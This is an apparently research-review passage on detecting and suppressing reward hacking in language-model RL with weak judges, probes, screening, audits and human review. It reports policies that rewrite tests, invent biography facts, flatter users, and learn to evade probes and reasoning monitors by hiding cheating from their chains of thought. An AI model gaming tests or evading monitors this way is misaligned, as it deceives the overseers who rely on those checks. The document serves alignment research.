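Very heavy penalties caused a different problem: in some runs the policy collapsed and stopped giving correct answers altogether. This happened in 40% of runs with a proportional penalty at twice the test reward. Suppose an honest attempt gets a suspicion score of 0.3 and an answer that makes no attempt gets 0.03. With a maximum penalty of 6, the honest attempt loses 1.8 and the non-answer loses 0.18. If honest attempts succeed one time in five, they earn −0.7 on average and the non-answer earns about 0.3, counting the reward for compiling in both cases. Training therefore favours the non-answer,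 and the policy soon produces little else. Collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs. Two of those 12 used a different reward for the tests and involved no avoidance of a monitor.

In one run with the probe at its most sensitive setting, the probe became much worse at detecting hacks without any visible sign. The policy never took up hacking. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them false alarms, and almost none by step 400, so a developer would have seen an honest policy and a probe that rarely flagged it. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on a stored set of hacks from other runs. Its recall was 89% when it read the starting model and 48% when it read the trained policy. Penalising false alarms had taught the policy to lower the probe's readings, and the probe would have missed about half of any hacks that appeared later.

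### Screening helps with probes but not with language models

In Wong and colleagues' runs with a probe, screening prevented drift but not the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with language model judges had no benefit.

The timing of evasion suggests a reason for the difference, though Wong and colleagues did not test it separately. Drift appeared only after hacks had taken over, and under screening, groups made up entirely of hacks no longer provide a training signal. Screening therefore prevents evasion that the policy learns late, but it doesn't affect hacks that get past the monitor from the start. A language model that reads only the output is vulnerable to these early hacks, and it has no internal readings for screening to protect.

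A penalty also fails when the weak monitor has a permanent blind spot. Ward and colleagues set up tasks in which the monitor can detect some hacks but never flags the others. Policies penalised for the detectable hacks ended up with a high rate of undetectable hacking, and the filtered policies had a similar rate.

Research outside language models gives some support for filtering responses out instead of penalising them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), an agent in small simulated environments forecasts how training on a new experience would change its behaviour, and rejects experiences that are harmful by its current values. Discarding the rejected experiences worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. However, a cruder filter that discarded every experience with a surprising reward also removed useful ones and kept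 the agent from reaching its best performance. The comparison has limited relevance to a language model judge, because the agent checks a forecast of its own behaviour and has no separate monitor to evade.

### Why a perfect screen failed in four runs of ten

Most surprisingly, hacking took over in four of ten runs that used the true labels for screening, even though no hack ever contributed to the reward signal.

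The cause was the definition of a hack, which covered only coding responses that replaced the test function and failed to solve the problem. A response that replaced the test function but also solved the problem counted as correct, so it passed the screen and earned the full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the tests. A policy with that habit hacks whenever it can't find the solution, and the screen removes those hacks without discouraging the habit.

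The running example makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the policy solves one problem in three whether or not it replaces the tests, and its replacement tests always pass. With the fixed baseline of 1, perfect labels give these advantages:

| Response | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the tests, solves the problem | +2 | +2 |
| Replaces the tests, doesn't solve it | −1 | 0 |
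| Average when the policy replaces the tests | 0 | +0.67 |
| Average when it leaves the tests alone | 0 | 0 |

Under screening, the policy gets a low reward for every failure where it left the tests alone and for none where it replaced them. Among the responses that remain, replacing the tests is therefore associated with success. With a penalty, neither approach has an advantage. The actual gap was probably smaller than 0.67, because some replacement tests failed on the policy's own program, and those responses stayed in training with a low reward.

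Wong and colleagues address this by combining screening with a monitor that flags too much, so it also catches attempts that happen to be harmless. A weak judge could have an advantage over perfect labels here. If it can't tell whether a program is correct, it may flag every response that interferes with the tests, in which case interfering is never rewarded.

Perfect labels worked better as a filter before reinforcement learning than as a penalty during it. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the examples they used for fine-tuning, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning while true accuracy rose to about 78%. In separate runs without that filter, they subtracted a flat penalty from detected hacks during reinforcement learning. True performance recovered and kept improving, and the benefit extended to other coding problems. As they increased the penalty for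 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking fell from 38% to 15% on one outside benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Filtering requires reliable labels only once, for a fixed set of data, whereas the penalty requires them for every new response. These experiments used accurate labels, so they show the best that each use of a verdict can achieve.

### Medical advice and biographies

In the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues compared standard monitors with versions improved using lessons from coding. For the improved versions, they lowered the threshold to catch more hacks, trained the policy on easier prompts, replaced the language model judge with a more capable one, and used the probe for screening instead of as a penalty.

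On the medical questions, the standard probe didn't reduce flattery. The improved probe cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and lowered medical performance by about one point. The improved language model judge cut flattery by 23 points with no loss of performance, while the standard judge produced only part of that reduction.

Screening did surprisingly little harm, given how many honest answers the improved probe discarded. Lowering the probe's threshold raised recall from 18% to 75% on a held-out set, but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 48%. Screening only removed the wrongly flagged answers from training, whereas a penalty at the same threshold would have pushed the policy away from them.

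The monitors differed much more on the biography task. The standard versions did nothing to prevent invented facts. The improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 86 points, suppressing it fully, mainly because it used a lower threshold and a more capable model. The improved probe reduced the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in a held-out set but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. With this probe, screening and easier prompts made the results slightly worse, so not all the findings from the coding task applied here.

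Some of the damage remained even with the successful judge. The accuracy score below is the share of the policy's claims that a fact-checking model could confirm from the start of the subject's Wikipedia article.

| Biography policy | Detail score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
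| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Training with the improved judge stopped the policy from inventing facts on a large scale, but it raised accuracy by only 0.09, compared with 0.26 for training without the loophole.

### An earlier study with a different result for probes

An earlier, smaller study, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, December 2025), used the same policy and coding loophole. Penalties suppressed hacking more reliably than screening did. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screened runs and only one penalised run. Screening did less harm to the policy's coding ability, which was 2.3 points higher than with a penalty from an equally accurate monitor. This is probably because GRPO applies a penalty to the whole response, so a false alarm also discourages the good code in it.

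| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per configuration | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps in coding | 200 | 400 |
| Data used to train the standard probe | Hacks from the same task | Unrelated examples of deception |
| Penalty from the standard probe | No run hacked | Most runs hacked |
| Screening with the true labels | No run hacked | 4 of 10 runs hacked |
| Screening with a language model judge | 2 of 3 runs hacked | No benefit from screening |

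The studies disagree most clearly about probe penalties. In the earlier study, a probe penalty limited hacking to at most three responses per run and outperformed a more accurate simulated monitor. Differences in the probes' training data probably explain most of the disagreement. In the later study, Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from the coding task, and it suppressed hacking too.

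However, that later probe's training examples came from three unmonitored runs. When Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the probe penalty, the activations didn't drift, but in seven runs with the data in a new order they drifted by −0.32, at least as much as with the standard probe, even though hacking stayed suppressed. The earlier study did not measure drift, so its successful runs could have weakened the probe in the same way. Few developers could avoid this by training a new probe for every run, because they would first have to complete each run without a monitor.

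The results for perfect screening are easier to reconcile. If 40% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time ($0.6^3$). The earlier runs were also half as long, and attempts to replace the tests were still becoming more common during those runs. The hacking rate after training was already 0.9% with perfect screening, compared with about zero with a perfect penalty.

The earlier study also found two ways an intervention can fail without the policy learning any evasion. In one run, an inaccurate probe screened out more than half of the responses. Few responses were left in each update, so the hacks that the probe missed had a large influence, and hacking became dominant within a few steps. In another run, a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy applied a penalty of 3. Hacks earned 0.8 on average, while honest attempts that failed mostly earned 0.5, so training still favoured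 hacking on problems that the policy couldn't solve. If we ignore false alarms, the penalty $P$ would have had to exceed 3.33 to reverse this ($3.5 - 0.9P < 0.5$).

The researchers made more cautious claims as they ran more experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two tasks, called these interventions a viable way to control reward hacking. In the abstract of a later conference version, Wong and colleagues claimed that improved monitors reduced hacking in the medical and biography tasks "from 70-100% to 0%". In the current abstract, they claim only that some interventions reduce hacking to its level before training.

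### Advice for a developer with a weaker judge

Wong and colleagues recommend choosing judges for robustness and for errors that don't follow a shared pattern, instead of for accuracy alone. They advise developers to accept many false alarms in return for high recall, to screen instead of penalising when the monitor is a probe, and to include easier problems in training. They also recommend training the probe on hacks from the task itself where practical. These recommendations work best together, since a sensitive probe did well on the medical questions when used for screening, but the run in which recall fell to 48% used one as a penalty.

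They also recommend using a larger language model as the judge, but a developer who chose a weaker judge because it is more trusted can't follow that advice. Neither study tested a judge weaker than the policy. The language models in the later experiments were all far larger than the policy, and the earlier study used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is surely more capable than a model with four billion parameters. The probes are not separate, weaker models either. More capable judges lost less accuracy in training, so a judge weaker than the policy might well lose more, but that prediction extrapolates from four models that were all much stronger than the policy.

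All the evidence also comes from one small policy that didn't reason before answering. A larger one might find subtler hacks or solve more problems honestly. The researchers knew every loophole in advance and could label each hack automatically. They used labelled examples from the same tasks to set the language model judge's threshold, because they found it hard to calibrate otherwise. A developer who doesn't yet know what the policy will exploit has no such examples, and would have to choose the threshold by how many apparently honest responses the judge flags early in training.

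## The verdict as a trigger for human review

A developer who doesn't trust a weak judge enough to let it change the reward can have a human reviewer read the responses it flags and decide whether each one is a hack. If it is, the developer can record the hack and leave training alone, repair the task or the grader so that the hack stops working, or lower the reward for that response. These options put very different amounts of pressure on the policy to evade the judge.

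### Recording the flag

If the developer only records flags, a hack in the running example keeps its advantage of +2 whether or not the judge flags it. The evasion gain is zero, but training still favours hacking. In the earlier example of 80 hacks the judge always flags and 20 it always misses, both kinds now grow at the same rate:

$$80\,e^{2t} + 20\,e^{2t} = 100\,e^{2t}$$

The judge's recall stays at 80%, and the number of flags rises with the number of hacks. The developer can even work out the share of hacks $h$ from the share of flagged responses $\phi$, given the recall $\rho$ and the false positive rate $f$:

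$$h = \frac{\phi - f}{\rho - f}$$

With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a flag rate of 6.5% means that 2% of responses are hacks, and a flag rate of 20% means that 20% are. If flagged responses were penalized, recall would fall, and estimates that still assumed 80% would be increasingly too low. Recall can also fall without a penalty, for instance if the policy finds a more reliable hack that the judge happens to miss.

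Recording the judge's verdicts gives the developer information that they eventually have to use. Restarting the run with a new random seed until the judge raises few flags would be a mistake, because this is best-of-n selection over whole runs and favours runs whose hacks the judge misses.

### Repairing the task or the grader

A repair takes the reward away from every response that uses the loophole, including those the judge didn't flag. Rewording a hack therefore gains nothing once the loophole is closed. (OpenAI has used its monitor's flags to find faulty environments.) In the example of 100 hacks, the result depends on whether the 20 missed hacks use the same loophole as the 80 flagged ones. If they do, all 100 now fail the tests and have an advantage of −1, so their number falls as $100\,e^{-t}$. If they use a different one, the total is

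$$80\,e^{-t} + 20\,e^{2t}$$

which is the same as under a penalty of 3. After several repairs, the loopholes still open will mostly be ones the judge can't recognise.

A repair in the middle of a run may also work slowly. If every response to a prompt uses the closed loophole, they all earn the same failing reward, and GRPO gets no signal from that prompt. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested this in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, starting from a Qwen3-4B policy that already hacked in 24% of its responses. For 40 steps, every hack earned the same reward as an ordinary failure, as it would after a perfect repair. In the last ten steps, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of responses in three runs. When a hack instead scored as far below an ordinary failure as a pass scores above it, hacking disappeared in all three runs. A developer who finds a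 loophole late may therefore do better to return to an earlier checkpoint after the repair, or to temporarily penalise attempts to use the closed loophole.

### A weaker model as repairer

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can also write the repairs. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden tasks against three stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. The procedure first moves grading into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for. One instance of the weaker model then reads the grader's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task. When it succeeds, another instance writes a repair, and the search starts again on the repaired task, for up to 15 rounds.

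A repair counts only if a reviewing model finds no weakened tests, all the known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh solver can complete the task. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that succeed | The same, with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
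| Original | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Separate grading only | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Separate grading and repairs | 91% | 12% | 63% |
| Repairs without the three checks | 71% | 8% | 58% |
| Repairs by a model that couldn't see the grader's code | 94% | 26% | 91% |

Much of the improvement came from separate grading, before the weaker model had repaired anything. The repairs mattered more against an attacker who could read the grader's code, though the attacker's 63% success rate is still high. The three checks were also essential, since without them the repairs blocked about a fifth of honest attempts. The final tasks cost about $1.45 each in model fees, far less than an engineer's time would cost.

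In this experiment, the weaker model found its own exploits. In training, a flagged response from the policy could provide the exploit instead, and the same loop could continue from there. Nobody has tested this yet, and Zeng and colleagues list it as future work. The weaker model could both solve and exploit all 102 of their tasks, so the results don't cover loopholes beyond its ability. A policy in training usually doesn't have the grader's code, but it can learn from thousands of attempts, so we can't tell from either column of cheating rates how well the repairs would work against it.

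The policy itself could report faulty tasks. Some tasks are impossible as set, for instance because a file is missing, and then a hack is the only way to earn a reward. A developer could allow the policy to stop and appeal, with evidence that a cheap judge can check, and send unclear appeals on to a stronger judge and finally to a person. To discourage frivolous appeals, the policy could state a probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed and receive the reward

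$$-(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when $p$ is the true probability, so exaggeration doesn't pay. The design resembles a court system, and it has the same weakness at every level: a hack that convinces the judge never reaches the next one. It therefore needs random checks of cases that nobody has disputed. The appeals judge is also one more judge whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

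### When a confirmed hack costs reward

Suppose reviewers check a share $a$ of flagged responses and a share $r$ of unflagged ones, and each hack they confirm loses $L$. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the evasion gain is

$$(R - b - rL) - (R - b - aL) = L(a - r)$$

When reviewers read every flagged response and nothing else, the gain from evading the judge is $L$, the same as under an automatic penalty of that size. Human review removes the harm from false alarms. Honest attempts in the running example average 0 instead of −0.15, so the developer can use a more sensitive threshold. But confirming the flags does not reduce the pressure to evade the judge. With $L = 3$, also checking 10% of unflagged responses lowers the gain only from 3 to 2.7. For any penalty above zero, the gain is zero only when $a = r$, meaning that reviewers choose what to read without regard to the flag.

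Random checks of unflagged responses can still deter hacking if the expected loss exceeds what a missed hack gains. That requires $rL > R - b$, or in the running example

$$L > \frac{2}{r}$$

Passing the tests in this task earns a reward of 3. The penalty must exceed 20 if reviewers check one in ten unflagged responses, and 200 if they check one in a hundred.

### Inspection games

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to break the rules. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) groups such games with work on tax compliance and costly state verification, where a principal must pay to find out whether a report is true. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to one model that solves tasks and another that audits it. They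 start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of punishment.

In their basic game, the two sides cannot settle on fixed choices. If the solver is always honest, audits are a waste of money and the auditor stops, but once the auditor stops, hacking pays again. In the only equilibrium, both sides mix. Write $\Omega$ for the extra gain from hacking, $v$ for the auditor's reward for a catch, $k$ for the cost of an audit and $e$ for the cost of a false alarm. The audit rate $r^*$ and the share of hacks $h^*$ are then

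$$r^* = \frac{\Omega}{L}, \qquad h^* = \frac{k + e}{v + e}$$

With $\Omega = 2$, the first formula gives the same threshold as before. The second doesn't contain $L$. A heavier penalty lowers the audit rate at equilibrium but leaves the amount of hacking unchanged, because the auditor responds by checking less. Agarwal and colleagues also show that gradual learning may not settle at this equilibrium, which is why they keep adjusting the rewards during training. A company that cuts its review team whenever flags become rare could similarly see hacking return.

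The inspector can do better by committing to a rate of checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover gets a higher payoff by announcing the inspection strategy in advance. The auditor also commits first in *Audit Games* (2013), which uses the example of a hospital auditing employees' access to health records. A policy in training doesn't respond to an announcement, but the developer can get a similar effect by setting $r$ at the start and keeping it fixed even when reviewers stop finding anything.

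The analogy with Becker's theory is weaker when checks are rare. Offenders in his theory know the odds of being caught, but a policy learns only from the penalties it receives. If 2% of the responses in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs were hacks and the judge missed a fifth of them, checking 1% of the unflagged responses would catch about four missed hacks in the whole run. The policy may learn very little about the odds from four penalties.

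### Rare checks with large penalties

Experiments confirm that heavier fines are a poor substitute for more frequent audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the scores of a reward model of the same size. Two eight-billion-parameter reward models audited a random share of the responses. An audited response received their average score, minus a fine if the smaller reward model had overrated it by more than a set margin. Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product constant, so every combination should deter equally according to Becker's theory.

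| Audit rate | Size of fine | How often other judges preferred the trained policy to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with severe fines were hardly better than no audits, partly because a few heavily fined responses dominated the updates. Their advantages fell as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 under frequent audits. More frequent audits also put more of the larger models' scores into the reward, which would help even without deterrence. In a separate test at a 5% audit rate, audits without fines gave 68.0%, so better scores account for some of the improvement but probably not most of it.

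GRPO avoids such extreme advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this also limits the effect of a penalty. Li and colleagues show that no advantage in a group of $K$ responses can fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is a hack and the other 15 are honest failures. The hack has an advantage of +3.75 if nobody catches it. If a reviewer catches it, any penalty that puts its reward below that of a failure gives it an advantage of −3.75, so in the running example a penalty of 4 has the same effect as one of 4,000. Such hacks therefore have a negative expected advantage only if reviewers catch more than half of them, however large $L$ is.

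In their coding runs, Li and colleagues checked a third of the responses that passed the tests and gave each confirmed hack a reward of −2.5, compared with 3.5 for a pass. When they chose which responses to check at random, 46–56% of responses were hacks at the end, about the same as with no checks (53%). They then used the same budget of checks on the groups in which the fewest responses had passed, because a missed hack has the largest advantage in those groups (3.75 if it is the only one of 16 responses to pass, compared with 0.25 if 15 pass). Hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. These runs needed half as many checks as the random ones because the budget shrank as hacks became rarer.

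This rule checks all the passing responses in a group, so a hack is equally likely to be checked whether or not the judge would flag it. The evasion gain is therefore zero, and the checks are still far more effective than random ones. The rule fails with too few checks, though. It worked when Li and colleagues checked 20% of passing responses but not when they checked 10%. At 10%, a much heavier penalty reduced hacking to 2%, but the hacking later returned.

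Dividing the penalty by the chance of a check, known as inverse-probability weighting, makes the expected reward the same as if someone had checked every response. Li and colleagues tried this on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, and it also suppressed hacking once they turned off GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But the trained policies' solve rate on new problems was 6–12 percentage points lower than with the targeted checks, because the rare large penalties made the updates noisy. Moya and colleagues corrected the update instead of the reward, and reduced hacks in their half-billion-parameter model even when only a quarter of responses were checked.

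Wang and colleagues also tried audits triggered by something like a flag, auditing a response whenever the training reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model of similar size did. Here $a$ is 1 and $r$ is 0, so the evasion gain is largest for a given fine. Relative to a smooth trend, responses just below the threshold became 3.6 percentage points more common than under random audits, as would be expected if the policy were evading them. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6, so this is weak evidence of evasion. The policy didn't evade the audits on a large scale, and each audit improved it about as much as a random one did.

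None of these auditors was a weak model or a person. Li and colleagues used the problem's full test suite, which they treat as reliable. At the audit rates that worked, the suite checked thousands of responses, but human reviewers could rarely check a fifth of a run.

### Counting the hacks the judge missed

Whatever the developer does with confirmed hacks, the number of missed ones is harder to find out. Suppose a policy produces 100,000 outputs, about as many as in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, and 2% of them are hacks. With the usual recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5%, the judge's verdicts divide them as follows:

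| | Hacks | Honest outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

Only about a quarter of the flags are correct. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 540 hours. Reviewers would find about 1,600 hacks but not the 400 that the judge failed to flag. Because they would read only flagged samples, they also couldn't tell how many hacks the judge had missed.

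Zeng and colleagues' count of exploitable tasks may be too low, because their language model judge may have missed some hacks. The judge classed about 75% of the 4,848 cheating attempts that earned a pass as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no errors, which is good evidence that the judge's positive verdicts were sound. But the check doesn't show how many of the other 1,200 or so passing attempts were hacks that the judge misclassified as legitimate.

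To learn about missed hacks, reviewers have to read some unflagged outputs. Suppose they read 200 at random and find no hacks. If the true share of hacks among unflagged outputs is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

and 1.5% of 93,500 is about 1,400. At 95% confidence, then, up to 1,400 hacks could still be hidden, and the judge's recall could be little more than half. A clean sample was also quite likely here. With 400 missed hacks, 200 random reviews find none 42% of the time.

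*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) approaches the problem from the other side and considers how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. For a confidence level $C$ the number is

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

which comes to about 700 reviews in this example, at 95% confidence. A sample of 200 is even less use as a deterrent. It checks 0.2% of unflagged outputs, so the penalty would have to exceed 900.

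### Combining verdicts with a few human labels

The judge's verdicts can make a small number of reviews go further. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the outputs into groups (strata) by verdict, samples at random within each, and weights each result by the size of the group. If $W_s$ is stratum $s$'s share of all outputs and $\hat{p}_s$ is the share of hacks that reviewers find there, the estimate and its variance are

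$$\hat{h} = \sum_s W_s\,\hat{p}_s, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{h}) = \sum_s W_s^2\,\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}$$

The variance is smallest when the number of reviews $n_s$ is proportional to $W_s\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$. With 1,000 reviews, that means reviewing about 310 flagged outputs and 690 that the judge passed. Flagged outputs are only 6.5% of the total, so they get more than their proportional share, but most of the reviews still go to outputs that a team reading only flags would never check.

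The developer doesn't know the true shares in advance and has to start from a rough guess or a pilot sample. If the judge gives scores, the unflagged outputs just below the threshold deserve their own stratum, because most of the lies that evaded Cundy and Gleave's detector scored just below its threshold.

Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the judge's verdicts on all $N$ outputs and corrects them with $n$ random human labels:

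$$\hat{h} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \lambda f_j\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flagged output $i$, $y_j$ is 1 if the reviewer found a hack in output $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the verdicts get. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is still right on average, however bad the judge is, because the second sum corrects for the judge's errors.

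| Use of 1,000 reviews | Estimated number of hacks, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Random outputs, verdicts ignored | 2,000 ± 870 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 2,000 ± 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.24$ | 2,000 ± 790 |
| Stratified, best split | 2,000 ± 550 |

Taking the flags at face value ($\lambda = 1$) is worse than ignoring them, because three quarters of them are wrong. The best weight is about 0.24, the difference between the share of hacks among flagged outputs (24.6%) and unflagged ones (0.4%), but even that weight brings only a small gain. Most of the benefit comes from using the verdicts to choose which outputs to review. A developer who ignored them would need about 2,500 reviews to match the stratified sample.

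Both methods still work if the policy learns to evade the judge, whereas the formula for recorded flags assumes that recall hasn't changed. As the flags become less informative, the best $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate becomes ordinary random sampling. Both methods require reviewers to draw the samples at random and keep to them. If reviewers add outputs that look suspicious, they may find more hacks, but they can't count those in the estimate.

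### Reviewers make mistakes too

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise a hack when they see one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt this, including fatigue from frequent alerts, time pressure and deference to automated verdicts. It also predicts that the volume of AI output will grow faster than the capacity to review it. A queue in which three out of four flags are false seems likely to cause alert fatigue. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs and hiding the verdicts would at least prevent reviewers from deferring to the judge.

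If reviewers recognise only a share $q$ of the hacks they read, the evasion gain falls to $qL(a-r)$, but the deterrent weakens too. When confirmed hacks lose reward, training also favours hacks that get past the reviewers, so they become a second judge for the policy to exploit. Recording confirmed hacks without changing their reward doesn't create this pressure. If the loophole is repaired instead, recognising one example of a hack can be enough to prevent the rest.

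False confirmations matter most among unflagged outputs, where hacks are rare. A random sample of 1,000 of these outputs would contain about four real hacks. A reviewer who mistakes 1% of honest outputs for hacks would add about ten false ones, more than tripling the estimate of missed hacks. Having a second reviewer independently check each apparent hack would remove most of these errors with little extra work, since only about 14 of the 1,000 outputs would need a second review.

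## When a monitor's verdict leaks into the reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can help a weak monitor a great deal, because the monitor needs some programming skill to see that a program is a fake but hardly any to understand a written plan to skip the tests.

A policy's reasoning helps a monitor only if it reflects what the policy does next. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) explains why it often does. Language models learn from human text, so the reasoning that helps them most tends to be in ordinary language. Once a model has written down a plan to skip the tests, skipping them is a more likely continuation than a proper solution. If the hack then earns a reward, training reinforces both the plan and the hack.

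### GPT-4o as the monitor of a stronger model

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier reasoning model while OpenAI was training it on coding tasks. The policy was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and GPT-4o is a much weaker programmer than frontier reasoning models, so this is one of the few experiments where the judge was weaker than the policy. GPT-4o had no special training as a monitor, only instructions to look for solutions that got around the tests.

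During the run, the policy found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers checked the monitor's flags against the search results. They compared two versions of the monitor, one of them without access to the policy's reasoning. Precision, in the last row, is the share of flags that the text search confirmed.

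| | Actions and output only | Reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both hacks | 60% | 95% |
| Approximate precision | 81% | 77% |

Giving the same judge model access to the reasoning cut the share of hacks it missed from 40% to 5%. The precision figures are less informative, because a flag on any other kind of hack counts as a mistake.

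The recall figures cover only two crude hacks. The monitor also caught hacks that worked on single problems, such as copying a reference solution left in the environment by mistake. The researchers rarely found a hack in these tasks that it had missed, though they call this evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, caught far fewer hacks but enough to be somewhat useful.

In this run, people read the flagged responses and repaired the environments, and the verdicts did not enter the reward. Each hack soon became rare. The monitor detected the first hack at about the same time as the researchers, and the second before they did. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence that these repairs favoured hacks the monitor misses, though they acknowledge the risk.

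### The same judge as a penalty and as a filter

In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward. The policy, a less advanced reasoning model, could edit the tests and the testing framework, although its prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This measure misses other ways to cheat, so the true rate may have been higher.

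Here the monitor, GPT-4o, read only the reasoning. Without a penalty, the policy cheated increasingly often and wrote about it openly. By halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost every cheat, though nobody had changed it.

In the penalised run, the policy earned its reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o did not flag the reasoning. This amounts to a fixed penalty equal to the test reward, so when the policy cheated, avoiding a flag mattered as much to its reward as passing the tests. The policy wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. The reasoning before a cheat now looked like ordinary planning and didn't mention the cheat. Without the separate measure of cheating, a developer would have seen a policy that solved more problems and raised almost no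 flags.

Baker and colleagues also tried the monitor as a filter on the policies' outputs. They sampled up to 32 solutions to a problem, stopping when GPT-4o accepted one. Early in training, the penalised policy did better under this filter too, producing more genuine solutions and no more cheats than the unpenalised policy. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly for the penalised policy, while it stayed low for the unpenalised one.

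With the filter in place, the unpenalised policy often failed by mid-training to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, while the penalised policy always produced something the monitor accepted. A developer would notice the unpenalised policy's failure at once and could look for its cause.

In principle, a developer could stop training before the reasoning becomes misleading and keep the early benefits. Baker and colleagues could find that point only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. On ordinary tasks, the monitor's flags are often the only evidence of cheating, and they disappear whether the policy stops cheating or just stops writing about it.

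### What if the monitor had seen the actions?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor able to see the edited tests would probably have caught many of the simple cheats in the penalty experiment, even when the reasoning looked innocent. They hid the actions from the monitor to study the pressure on the reasoning by itself. They also expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without writing about them, though less so as models become more capable.

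The frontier run gives a rough idea of what a monitor with full access would lose. Suppose a penalty makes the reasoning useless to the monitor but leaves the actions as easy to judge as before. Recall would then fall from 95% to about 60%, the figure for the monitor that saw only actions and output. With the rewards from the running example and a penalty of 3, the average signal on hacking would change from

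$$2 - 0.95 \times 3 = -0.85 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 2 - 0.60 \times 3 = +0.2$$

Honest attempts average −0.15, so hacking scores lower than honest work at first and higher afterwards. The penalty would stop deterring hacks even though the monitor still caught most of them. Wong and colleagues' results also suggest that seeing the whole response isn't enough, because their judges saw it and still lost accuracy during training.

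### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

A developer can unintentionally put pressure on the reasoning. Language models that grade responses usually receive a transcript, and if it includes the reasoning, anything written there can change the score.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened during the training of several recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which lists GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (the complete records of the policy's attempts). OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training. The review describes the graders only as language models, so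 the case provides little evidence about weak judges in particular.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no clear difference in the rewards.
- It tracked a monitorability score, a measure of how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the reasoning, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score did not change, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
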